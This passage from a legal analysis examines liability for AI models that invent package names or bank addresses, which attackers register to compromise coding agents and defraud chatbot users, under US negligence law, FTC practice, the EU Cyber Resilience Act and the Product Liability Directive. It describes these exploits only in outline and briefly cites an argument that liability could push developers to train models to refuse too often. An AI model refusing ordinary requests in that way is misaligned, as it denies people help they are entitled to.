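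Two years later, in *Extending Learned Hand's Negligence Formula to Information Security Breaches*, Rustad and Koenig extended the idea to companies that hold personal data, proposing to judge them by Hand's formula. They split its probability term into the chance that someone takes the data and the chance that the thief misuses it. Misuse is less likely when a burglar steals a laptop, probably for the laptop itself, than when a gang breaks into a company's website for card numbers. They cite an estimate that a breach costs $90 to $305 per lost record, so a breach of 10,000 records would cost $900,000 to $3.05 million.

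Rustad and Koenig also want courts to ignore clauses that excuse careless data security. Customers can't see or control how a company protects data, so they haven't chosen the risk the way someone who signs a skydiving waiver has. In the installation case, the 2005 proposal would help the customers against the developer and the tool maker, and the 2007 version would help them against the retailer, which held their data.

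Critics answer that all software has flaws, so every company from a one-person shop to a global corporation would face lawsuits. The New Republic calls this a straw man, because a law can hold companies responsible for some vulnerabilities without covering all of them. Rustad and Koenig's proposal, for example, covers known vulnerabilities. For language models, a law limited in this way would also need to cover recurring names that a reasonable search would have found. Otherwise, a developer could avoid liability by never sampling its model to learn which names recur.

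The size of the possible damages is a more serious objection. Lawfare's *Bad Code* considers it unreasonable for users to bear all the costs, but warns that liability without realistic limits could crush the industry. It compares the problem to a lawsuit over a New York blackout, in which a man who had fallen in the dark sued the electricity company. The state's highest court dismissed the claim to keep liability to "a controllable degree". A vulnerability in popular software can likewise harm millions of people at once.

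Warner and Sloan agree in *Vulnerable Software* that software has too many vulnerabilities, but they consider developer liability unworkable. They would rely instead on social norms about which product risks are acceptable.

Musser objects to singling out vulnerabilities, and compares two disasters that each cost about $10 billion. In 2017, hackers backed by the Russian state hid destructive code in accounting software from a Ukrainian company, Linkos Group. In 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that shut down computers around the world. Linkos could hardly have stopped such capable attackers, while CrowdStrike seems to have skipped basic testing. Yet nearly all the recent proposals would expose Linkos to liability but not CrowdStrike, because nobody exploited CrowdStrike's bug.

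The same oddity would arise with agents. If the retailer's agent installed an attacker's package, the tool maker might have to pay. If the agent deleted the customer database without any attacker involved, the tool maker would owe nothing, even though it is more directly responsible for that mistake. Musser also fears that companies would rush out badly tested fixes for minor vulnerabilities, since they could be sued only over vulnerabilities. These are good reasons to extend liability to more kinds of error, but not to excuse the exploitable ones.

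### The American plan of 2023

Congress has considered liability for software vulnerabilities only in outline. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to plan the country's response to cyber threats, proposed a law covering software and hardware. It would make the company that assembles the final product liable for damage from attacks that exploit known vulnerabilities it had not fixed.

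The Biden administration went further in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, which called for legislation on liability for software products and services. It also planned a safe harbor, which would protect companies from liability if they followed recognised security practices. Pell and Dempsey (2024) note that people had called software liability the "third rail of cybersecurity policy", a subject too dangerous for politicians to touch.

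The strategy did not specify what kind of liability companies would face. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) distinguishes systems based on torts, in which victims sue, from systems based on regulation. Jim Dempsey of Stanford proposed a mixture. Companies would be strictly liable if they used any of a list of practices that nobody should use, and protected from liability if they followed secure coding practices. Courts would judge the remaining cases under product liability.

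The plan did not lead to a law. According to Musser, the Trump administration had shown no particular interest in software liability by late 2025, and in June of that year it had revoked much of a Biden order that set security requirements for federal contractors. Musser expected that only another major attack on the government might change the administration's attitude. Neither victim in the running cases can sue under the plan, which is therefore useful mainly as evidence that officials saw a gap in the law.

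### Known flaws as an unfair practice

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act without a new law because its statute already prohibits unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

The leading case is *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015). Hackers broke into the hotel group's computers three times and stole payment card details from more than 600,000 customers. The FTC alleged, among other failings, that one hotel's system had gone more than three years without a security update. A federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed. It rejected Wyndham's defense that the company was itself a victim of crime, reasoning that a business can treat its customers unfairly even when a criminal more directly causes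 the harm, if the business could have foreseen it.

The FTC has taken the same approach to known flaws that companies left unfixed. Equifax, a credit reporting company, failed to fix a vulnerability after receiving a warning in 2017, and hackers stole the data of about 147 million people. In 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC and other authorities. In January 2022, the FTC warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps against the Log4j flaw.

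The agency also accused the manufacturer ASUS of selling home routers with serious flaws and being slow to fix them or tell customers. Hackers had used the flaws to reach more than 12,900 storage devices. Under a 2016 settlement, ASUS had to set up a security programme and accept independent audits for 20 years.

A developer that learned of a false bank address and left its chatbot repeating it for a month would look much like these companies. It could argue that consumers can avoid the injury by checking the address, but few would know to do so. Its defense would be stronger if nobody had reported the address, because the FTC's cases mostly concern precautions that were already standard, and searching a model for invented names isn't yet one of them.

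Even a successful FTC case might not help the victims. Musser points out that such cases are meant to enforce the law rather than compensate victims, although Equifax's settlement did include a fund for consumers. FTC cases are also sporadic, and the agency's power over cybersecurity is still open to dispute.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act demands

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that can connect to a device or network. Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The Act also covers free products if the company supplies them as part of a business. The tool maker in the installation case is therefore a manufacturer.

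The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must assess its security risks in both intended and foreseeable uses, and design it accordingly. The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it reaches the market. The manufacturer must also take care that components from other companies don't make the product insecure. If it finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the component's maker and deal with the problem in its own product.

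The manufacturer must keep handling vulnerabilities after the sale, throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. It needs a policy on coordinated disclosure and a contact point that isn't fully automated. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. A company that releases a new version may fix only that one, provided users of older versions can switch to it for free, which suits developers that replace their models every few months.

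The reporting duties already apply. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to notify a national response team and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Products already on the market are not exempt. The manufacturer must send:

- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

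It must also tell affected users what has happened and what they can do. If it is too slow, the authorities may tell them instead.

The act treats a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The installation case would meet this test if the agent's unchecked installation counts as a vulnerability. If the tool maker denies that it does, it may still have to report a severe incident, such as one that leads to malicious code running on a user's network. Excluding hallucinations from its bounty programme would not release the tool maker from either reporting duty.

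Companies can also report near misses voluntarily. Softjourn, whose engineer noticed the attacker's package before installing it, could have done so if the act applied there. Reporting doesn't increase a company's liability.

### Whether the act reaches chatbots, coding tools and models

The answer depends largely on how the act treats remote services. A service that runs on the manufacturer's servers counts as part of a product if the manufacturer designed the service or is responsible for its design, and if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. The act doesn't cover a website that doesn't support a product, although a separate directive on network security covers many cloud services.

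Free and open-source software falls outside too, unless somebody supplies it commercially. Foundations and companies that give such projects long-term support have lighter duties. Applied to AI, these rules probably give the following results:

| Form of the AI product | Does the act apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on the programmer's computer | Yes | It is software that connects to a network |
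| Model on the same company's servers | Yes, as part of the agent | The agent can't work without it |
| Model on another company's servers | Unclear | The tool maker may not be responsible for its design |
| Chatbot in a phone app | Yes, including the model behind it | The app can't answer without the model |
| Chatbot on a website only | Probably not | It is a service, not part of a product |
| Model that developers rent out online | Probably not, by itself | It is a service until it supports a covered product |
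| Downloadable model, sold commercially | Probably | It is a component that other companies build into products |
| Downloadable model, free and not monetised | Probably not | Nobody supplies it commercially |

A consumer who gets a false bank address from a chatbot's phone app is using a product under the act, but one who gets the same answer from the same model in a web browser probably isn't. The risk is identical, so the difference is hard to defend as policy.

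It is unclear whether the act covers the weights of a downloadable model, because it defines software as computer code and weights are numbers. Developers usually publish weights together with code for running the model, and a court would probably treat the two as one product. It is also unclear whether publishing weights makes a model open-source, because the act's definition requires the source code to be openly shared, and many developers keep their training code and data secret.

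The act requires a tool maker that builds an agent on a free model to check that model, even though it came from somebody else. The tool maker can't use the model's origin as a defense, although it might in a dispute about a bounty. The act is therefore much stronger in the installation case than in the login case, where the false address may not be the kind of vulnerability the act covers and the chatbot may not be a product.

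Authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a product, and can fine it up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. From December 2027, consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches. The act doesn't entitle the retailer's customers to compensation, so they would have to seek it under product liability or national tort law.

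## How European product liability treats exploited software errors

An American court would first have to decide whether the agent or the chatbot is a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) largely settles that question by including software among the products for which a manufacturer is liable without fault. Under Article 10, victims have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive also stops a manufacturer from using a criminal's act to reduce its liability. But it covers only certain kinds of loss, which don't include stolen money.

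### When the new rules start

The directive replaces one from 1985. Member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the European market from that day. The original wording was "after 9 December". Because the old directive continues to cover only products from before that date, neither directive would have covered a product launched on the 9th. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the wording to "after 8 December".

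An older AI product may soon come under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as a new one, even if the modification is a software update. This is stated in the directive's recitals, which guide courts in reading its articles. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules once the developer replaces its model with a very different one. Under Article 4, a change is substantial if product safety law classifies it that way. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and must also create a new danger, change an existing one or increase the risk.

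Many governments are late in writing the EU Product Liability Directive into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's overview, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's government had consulted on a draft but still had no bill before parliament on 4 December.

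A country's delay in putting the directive into national law can hurt victims, because they usually can't enforce the directive against a private company in the meantime. Courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to sue the state for missing the deadline. Countries have little freedom over the content of their laws, since Article 3 prohibits both stricter and more lenient rules except where the directive allows them.

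### Which software counts, and who made it

The directive covers software whether it runs on the user's device or as a cloud service, and recital 13 names AI systems. It therefore covers a chatbot on a website, which the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover.

But recital 13 also says that information is not a product, so the rules don't apply to the content of an e-book or a media file. The developer in the login case would argue that a false bank address is information too. It could cite *VI v Krone*, a 2021 decision of the EU Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that bad advice doesn't make a printed newspaper a defective product.

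The consumer could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, whereas the chatbot's own operation produced the false address. According to Recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution". A court could accept either argument. The installation case avoids most of this difficulty because the agent ran the command itself.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name, so the tool maker is the agent's manufacturer. The model is a component, even if it runs on its developer's servers, because the agent can't work without it and the tool maker chose to connect the two. Under Article 8, the model's developer is liable alongside the tool maker if a defect in the model makes the agent defective. A victim can demand full compensation from either company, and national law determines how they divide the cost.

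The developer can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in the agent's design. It would argue that its model only suggested a wrong name, and that the tool maker let the agent install the package without checking. A tool maker that substantially retrained an open-weight model without the developer's involvement would count as the manufacturer of the altered model. If a manufacturer is based outside the European Union, victims can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

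### The safety people may expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, not by what the victim expected.

Courts must consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a product is defective, including its foreseeable use. Recital 31 of the Product Liability Directive extends this to predictable lapses, such as a machine operator losing concentration. A programmer who lets a coding agent choose a package is using the product normally, and so is a consumer who follows a chatbot's link. Courts must also consider how other products are likely to affect the product, whether it keeps learning after release, and any cybersecurity requirements. From December 2027, those requirements will include the main ones in the Cyber Resilience Act.

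Victims have less to prove under this test than under the American risk-utility test, because they don't have to propose a safer design. Evidence that other coding tools look a project up before fetching it would still help the retailer's customers. But it isn't enough by itself, since under Article 7 a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider whether the product failed to do so. This test applies to a lookup service that claims to catch invented package names.

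### Systems that everyone knows make mistakes

According to recital 31, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Article 7 does make a product's labelling and instructions relevant, so developers can argue that nobody is entitled to expect accuracy from a chatbot that displays a warning about mistakes under every answer. But people may predict that a product will go wrong and still be entitled to something safer. A carmaker, for example, couldn't excuse faulty brakes by telling drivers that brakes sometimes fail.

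A harder objection to answer is that no developer knows how to build a model that never invents a name. All five models Churilov tested invented names, at similar rates, and the public can't reasonably demand a model that nobody can build.

The victims can reply that the defect is the missing safeguard, not the invented name. People may have to accept that a model sometimes gets a name wrong, but they can expect an agent to stop before running a stranger's code. They can also expect a chatbot not to keep giving out a false bank address that its developer could have found by sampling. This argument is convincing for names that recur, but much weaker for a name that appears once in 100,000 answers.

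Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The developer of such a product therefore can't avoid liability by saying that it couldn't predict what its model would do.

Another complaint is that the directive treats advice from software more harshly than advice from people. A chapter heading in the German academic volume *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* refers to liability for services "by the back door". A librarian who gives someone the wrong web address would normally be liable only for carelessness, but a developer whose model made the same mistake could be liable even if it had been careful. One justification is that a model repeats its mistake to everyone who asks, while the librarian misleads only one person. That reasoning supports strict liability for recurring errors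 more than for isolated ones.

No court has yet applied the new test to a language model. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that judges will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

### Errors that become dangerous after release

A manufacturer normally isn't liable if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. A developer might try this defense, since a package name that a model invents is almost harmless until an attacker registers it.

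Under Article 11, a manufacturer can't use the defense if the defect is due to software, or to a missing safety update, within its control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. The developer in the login case can update its chatbot at any time, so it can't use the defense on the grounds that the fraudster registered the address after the launch.

The directive doesn't require manufacturers to provide updates (recital 51), but it makes them liable for damage if the lack of a necessary update leaves the product unsafe. They aren't liable for failing to install an update when only the product's owner can do so. This exception helps developers of open-weight models, who can't update other people's copies.

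Victims generally have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

### The attacker's crime and the victim's fault

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. This largely removes the dispute over superseding causes once the victim has shown that the product was defective and helped cause the damage.

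The rule could let victims recover much more. In the earlier American example, the retailer's customers recovered only half of their $1 million in losses under several liability. If the directive covered those losses, they could claim the full amount from the tool maker or, if its model was defective, from the developer. The retailer's carelessness wouldn't reduce their claim, because the retailer is also a third party.

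The victim's own fault can still reduce or eliminate the compensation. Recital 55 mentions people who carelessly fail to install an update that would have prevented the damage. A consumer who ignored a prominent warning about a particular bank address might likewise lose part of a claim.

### Getting and using the evidence

Victims rarely know how a model works or what its developer knew. Under Article 9, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The retailer's customers could request the agent's log and any tests in which the developer sampled its model for false names. The court can require the company to present this evidence clearly and must consider the protection of trade secrets.

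According to recital 42, a company may have to create a new document by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. This duty doesn't clearly extend to running new tests. If the developer had never sampled its model, the customers might have to hire an expert to sample it, which would be difficult if the developer had withdrawn that release.

Article 10 also tells courts to presume some facts unless the company disproves them:

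| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable or ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
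| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last presumption matters most for AI. Under Recital 48, machine learning is an example of complex technology, and claimants don't have to explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. According to the law firm Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make this presumption easier to use, but the firm doubts that the directive allows such a change.

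The presumption about obvious malfunctions may help claimants less. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A chatbot's link to a forged bank page seems nearly as clear a failure, but the developer could argue that the chatbot was working as usual when it gave a plausible but false answer.

Germany's industry federation, the BDI, complains in an entry in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister (2026) that the reform shifts the balance against industry, creates legal uncertainty and invites abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to read the new rules narrowly and protect trade secrets better. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, because a list of the false names a model often gives could help attackers. Courts can address it by limiting who sees the evidence. Without any disclosure, a developer could win only because nobody outside the company can see its records.

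### Undiscoverable defects and contract terms

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Under Recital 52, this is judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what the manufacturer knew. A developer that never sampled its model therefore can't defend itself by saying it didn't know about the recurring names, because sampling would have revealed them.

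Even a rare false name might not count as an undiscoverable defect, since enough sampling would find it. Under negligence law, the developer could argue that the search wasn't worth the cost. Under the directive, its better argument would be that a model that gives a false name once in 100,000 answers isn't defective. Member states may also restrict the defense for undiscoverable defects. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

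Article 15 prevents companies from excluding or limiting this liability by contract, so a chatbot's terms of use can't stop the consumer from claiming compensation or cap the amount. National law can't cap it either.

### Which people and losses the directive covers

Only natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, can receive compensation for their own losses. Article 6 limits their claims to three kinds of damage:

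- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

Compensation covers the financial losses that result from such damage and, if national law allows it, pain and suffering. Under Recital 24, pure economic loss and privacy violations don't trigger liability by themselves. Recital 20 distinguishes destroying data from leaking it, so copying a person's files is not covered damage even if the thief later uses them for fraud.

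European product liability law exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging for the software ends the exemption, and so does asking for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a tool maker builds a commercial agent on an exempt model, the tool maker, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, it is unclear whether publishing a model's weights is enough to make the model open-source.

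### The two cases step by step

Suppose that both products came out after 8 December 2026 and that the victims live in a country that has passed the necessary law. The retailer has no claim because it is a company. Even a shopkeeper trading under her own name couldn't recover the cost of business data or lost sales. The other victims get further:

| Question | Retailer's customers | Consumer in the login case |
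|---|---|---|
| Is there a product? | Yes, the agent | Probably, but the developer will call the address information |
| Is it defective? | Probably, if it installs unknown code unchecked | Arguably, if the false address recurs |
| Who could be liable? | Tool maker, and the developer if its model is defective | Developer |
| Does the crime reduce liability? | No | No |
| Does the victim's fault reduce it? | No | Possibly, for not checking the address |
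| Is the victim a natural person? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the directive cover the loss? | No, because it consists of copied data and stolen money | No, because it is stolen money |

Both claims fail on the last question. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that companies selling AI agents under their own brands are likewise liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. The customers and the consumer could therefore prove every other part of their cases and still receive nothing under the directive.

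They may have other claims, which the directive leaves intact. The customers could seek compensation from the retailer under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation if it failed to protect their data properly. The consumer might get the savings back from the bank, since European payment rules usually require banks to refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, unless the customer was grossly negligent. The bank couldn't then use the directive to recover the money from the developer, because Article 5 lets it take over the consumer's claim under the directive, and the consumer has no such claim here.

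A fault-based claim would depend on national law. French law generally allows people to recover purely financial losses caused by someone else's carelessness, while German law usually doesn't. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that European lawmakers are divided over reviving such rules.

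### How one changed fact can rescue a claim

Suppose the attacker's package also erases family photos from the programmer's laptop, which held the only copy, and a specialist recovers them for €1,500. The programmer is a natural person, the photos are private data and the recovery bill results from their destruction, so the tool maker would owe the €1,500 if the agent was defective. The programmer wouldn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and the attacker's crime wouldn't reduce the amount. If the programmer had carelessly turned off the agent's approval step, a court might reduce the amount, for example by a fifth to €1,200.

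The claim depends on small details. If the programmer could download the photos again for free, there would be no financial loss to compensate. If the package had erased the retailer's customer records instead, the directive wouldn't cover the damage, because the retailer used those records for business. The programmer could therefore recover €1,500 while the customers recovered none of the $1 million they lost because of the same package.

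The login case changes less if the consumer becomes seriously depressed after losing the $40,000 and a doctor certifies the illness. The directive covers psychological harm, so the consumer could claim for therapy and lost earnings if the chatbot was defective and the court accepted that the defect caused the illness. The consumer could still not recover the savings, because their loss caused the illness rather than resulting from it.

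## Proposals for negligence, strict liability and regulation

Neither the European directive nor most American product liability law covers the victims' financial losses. Scholars and legislators have proposed other rules, some of which would cover these losses. They disagree about who should pay for a model's errors and whether making developers pay makes models safer.

### Negligence, extended

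Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, wants negligence to remain the main rule for AI developers. He first considers misuse, such as a beginner learning enough coding from a model to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft because the model was good at teaching coding. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if releasing the model in that form was unreasonable.

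Ramakrishnan is more broadly concerned with externalized benefits, benefits to society that the developer can't charge for. A company that pays for all the harm its model does but receives only part of the benefit will be too cautious. For example, people ask chatbots about safe and dangerous doses of common medicines. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to hurt themselves, it would train the model to refuse far too often.

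This argument is much weaker for invented names. Nobody needs the name of a package that doesn't exist, so a model can stop giving such names without becoming less useful. Only crude precautions, such as refusing to recommend any little-known package, would deprive users of much. Ramakrishnan himself finds it plausible that a developer should be liable without proof of fault when a medical chatbot makes up plainly inaccurate information, but not when it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

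He would also make carelessness easier to prove. Under his "malfunction doctrine", a plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could reach a jury without other evidence of carelessness. Courts already allow a similar inference when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had been careful. A model would count as malfunctioning if it did something that would be a serious wrong for a person, or if it violated a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that sends a bank's customer to a forged login page seems to violate such an expectation. Many specialists used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, so the doctrine would help plaintiffs who can't find an expert witness.

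Compensating victims for financial losses would require a further change in the law. Ramakrishnan's main proposal covers models that behave like fraudsters or thieves, not chatbots that give out a wrong address by mistake. But he also suggests a duty to avoid causing economic loss by releasing a model that violates the clear safety expectations of consumers or third parties. That duty would cover the login case and probably the installation case. Courts may resist it because one false name can harm very many people.

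Other objections concern who would set the standard of care. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, points out that judges and juries without expertise would decide what had been reasonable, often years after the event. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) adds that programmers have never agreed on what reasonable software development is. He suggests that courts judge developers by the customs of their profession, as they do doctors and lawyers.

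Professional standards would help the victims get past the economic loss rule, which doesn't apply to professional malpractice. But no developer has announced that it reserves the names its model invents, so a developer that did nothing might be following the custom. Choi would still allow liability for obviously unacceptable practices, which could include continuing to recommend a package after a warning that it contains malware.

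### Strict liability

If a neighbour's pet tiger bites off someone's hand, the neighbour pays, however careful they were. The law calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates large risks even when people take care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* applies this reasoning to the most advanced AI. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, in Tech Policy Press, makes the same argument by comparing AI to dynamite and nuclear waste.

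Weil's case depends on model behaviour that nobody can predict or prevent. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that a court can't find negligence unless it can name a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take. Even if the developer skipped some testing, the plaintiff must show that the testing would have prevented the harm, which is hard when nobody can trace how the model produced its answer.

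Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself careless, as it can when a company sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Courts also require less proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that a jury may infer that an act caused an accident if the act was wrongful because it made that kind of accident more likely.

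This dispute matters little for names that recur, because the missing precaution is easy to identify and an expert can test whether it would have worked. Strict liability would still spare victims from proving carelessness, but the rule for abnormally dangerous activities fits these cases poorly. It covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, and stolen customer data isn't why people consider AI that dangerous. The newer Restatement also excludes activities in common use, and many programmers use coding agents.

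Weil has a separate proposal for disasters that lawsuits can't deter because no company could pay for the damage. According to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he would change tort law so that people could sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". The developer would pay punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish and deter, for the larger disaster it had risked. The theft of $40,000 from a savings account wouldn't lead to these damages because it doesn't show that the developer risked a larger disaster.

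Critics doubt that strict liability suits AI in general. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) calls the proposal to apply it "across-the-board" a siren song. Choi objects more specifically that strict liability is supposed to make the best-informed party use what it knows, but it only penalises developers who don't know how to prevent a harm at reasonable cost. Developers do know how to do this for recurring names, so his objection supports strict liability here more than it undermines it.

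Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would decide product by product whether to impose enterprise liability. He asks what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Financial advice fails his test because a market crash hits everyone at once, which makes the losses uninsurable. The risk from invented names meets the test only in part. Developers can reduce it and insurers already cover theft, but a name that every model invents could produce many claims at once. Logue also designed his framework for physical harm, which neither victim suffered.

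### A product liability framework

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, uses medical devices as a model in *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024). American regulators approve many devices before sale, but software that keeps changing also needs supervision afterwards. Sharkey argues that product liability can provide some of that supervision, because lawsuits uncover information about how products fail that regulators can then use. Her argument applies well to names invented by AI models, since each release produces different ones and an attacker may register a name long after the launch.

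Ramakrishnan is open to product liability but thinks its supporters overlook its limits. Product liability covers commercial sale and distribution, so it may not apply when a developer uses a model only inside the company or when someone steals a model. It also focuses the jury on the finished product rather than on how the company tested it. Neither limit helps the developers in the running cases, because their products are commercial and the failures show up in the products themselves. The economic loss rule is a harder problem, and Sharkey's framework would not remove it by itself. Sharkey and Kenneth Abraham have since argued that different AI harms need different rules, including negligence for some and no liability for others.

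### No new liability

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, favours a federal moratorium on state AI rules. As summarised in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he argues that differing state liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers most, and that it is too early to rely on tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. Defending one lawsuit can indeed cost a small company more than years of precautions. But sampling is cheap even for small companies, since Churilov paid only $11 to sample DeepSeek's model.

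Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, would place liability on applications instead of models. In a 2024 post that Ramakrishnan cites, he limits liability to "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs". The tool maker would then be liable in the installation case. The rule would not shield the developer in the login case, which runs the chatbot itself. Ng's rule usefully targets the company that decides what an agent may install, but every tool maker would have to guard separately against errors that the developer could correct once.

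Supporters of open-source models stress that access to the weights lets independent researchers study a model closely and smaller companies compete with the largest ones. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote in 2024 that security experts generally agree that the "benefits of open sourcing security tools for defenders outweigh the harms". Liability for everything that strangers do with a published model could end open releases. A duty to sample the model before publishing it would be far less burdensome.

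### Whether liability makes models safer

Many supporters of liability expect it to start a "race to the top" in safety, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. The evidence here comes from other industries rather than language models, and some of it supports this expectation. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private lawsuits helped start car recalls, and the Kia and Hyundai settlements paid for physical repairs. But he also cites vaccines, where the threat of lawsuits drove manufacturers out of the market until Congress protected them.

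Liability should work well against recurring names if victims can find out what happened, because the precaution is cheap and developers know about it. The earlier estimate was that attackers would compromise 48 machines a year at a loss of $20,000 each, and that a $200,000 blocklist would prevent half of that loss, or $480,000. The blocklist is worth its cost, but if only one victim in twenty can trace the theft to the model, the developer saves just $24,000 in damages by paying for it. Requiring tool makers to keep complete logs might therefore improve safety as much as changing the standard of liability.

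### Why a developer might prefer not to look

Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from investigating their own models. A company that tests for a danger creates documents that plaintiffs can use to show it knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have long had the same incentive not to test. He considers the problem worse for AI because regulators don't yet require thorough testing and most of the expertise is inside the companies. Strict liability wouldn't remove the problem, since evidence of what a company knew would still increase the damages.

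A hypothetical developer is deciding whether to list the false names its model gives out. It expects one $1 million claim a year. The victims win 40% of the time if the developer never looked for false names, 80% if it made a list and ignored it, and 10% if it blocked the names it found. If it ignored the list, it also faces a 20% chance of $2 million in punitive damages. As before, sampling costs $20,000, maintaining the blocklist costs $180,000, and blocking stops half of the attacks.

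| Developer's choice | Cost of precautions | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Makes a list and ignores it | $20,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,220,000 |
| Makes a list and blocks the names | $200,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Same, if blocking costs $2 million | $2,020,000 | $50,000 | $2,070,000 |

With these made-up but plausible numbers, the developer does best to look and act if blocking is cheap. Ramakrishnan's problem arises when blocking is expensive, because the developer then does best not to look, and nobody warns the registries, which could have blocked the names themselves.

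Not knowing about a model's predictable errors protects its developer less than similar ignorance would protect a chemical company. A plaintiff's expert can sample the same model for very little money, and negligence covers what the developer should have known as well as what it did know. Developers are most tempted to remain ignorant about models they plan to withdraw soon, because outsiders may be unable to repeat the test after the withdrawal.

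A developer can reasonably worry that attackers would use the list if it were published, even though Churilov found no sign that publication led to more registrations. Sending the list privately to the registries would avoid most of that risk.

### Making it worthwhile to look

A safe harbor would protect developers from liability if they search for recurring names by an approved method and fix what they find. In the example it would save the developer only another $50,000, so its main benefit is certainty. It could also protect developers whose tests miss the errors. Spira and colleagues found that one phrasing of a request could make a coding tool look safe while another produced false addresses almost every time. A developer that tested only the approved phrasing would be immune, and the victims would bear the loss. Treating the search as evidence of care that a plaintiff could rebut would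 be safer.

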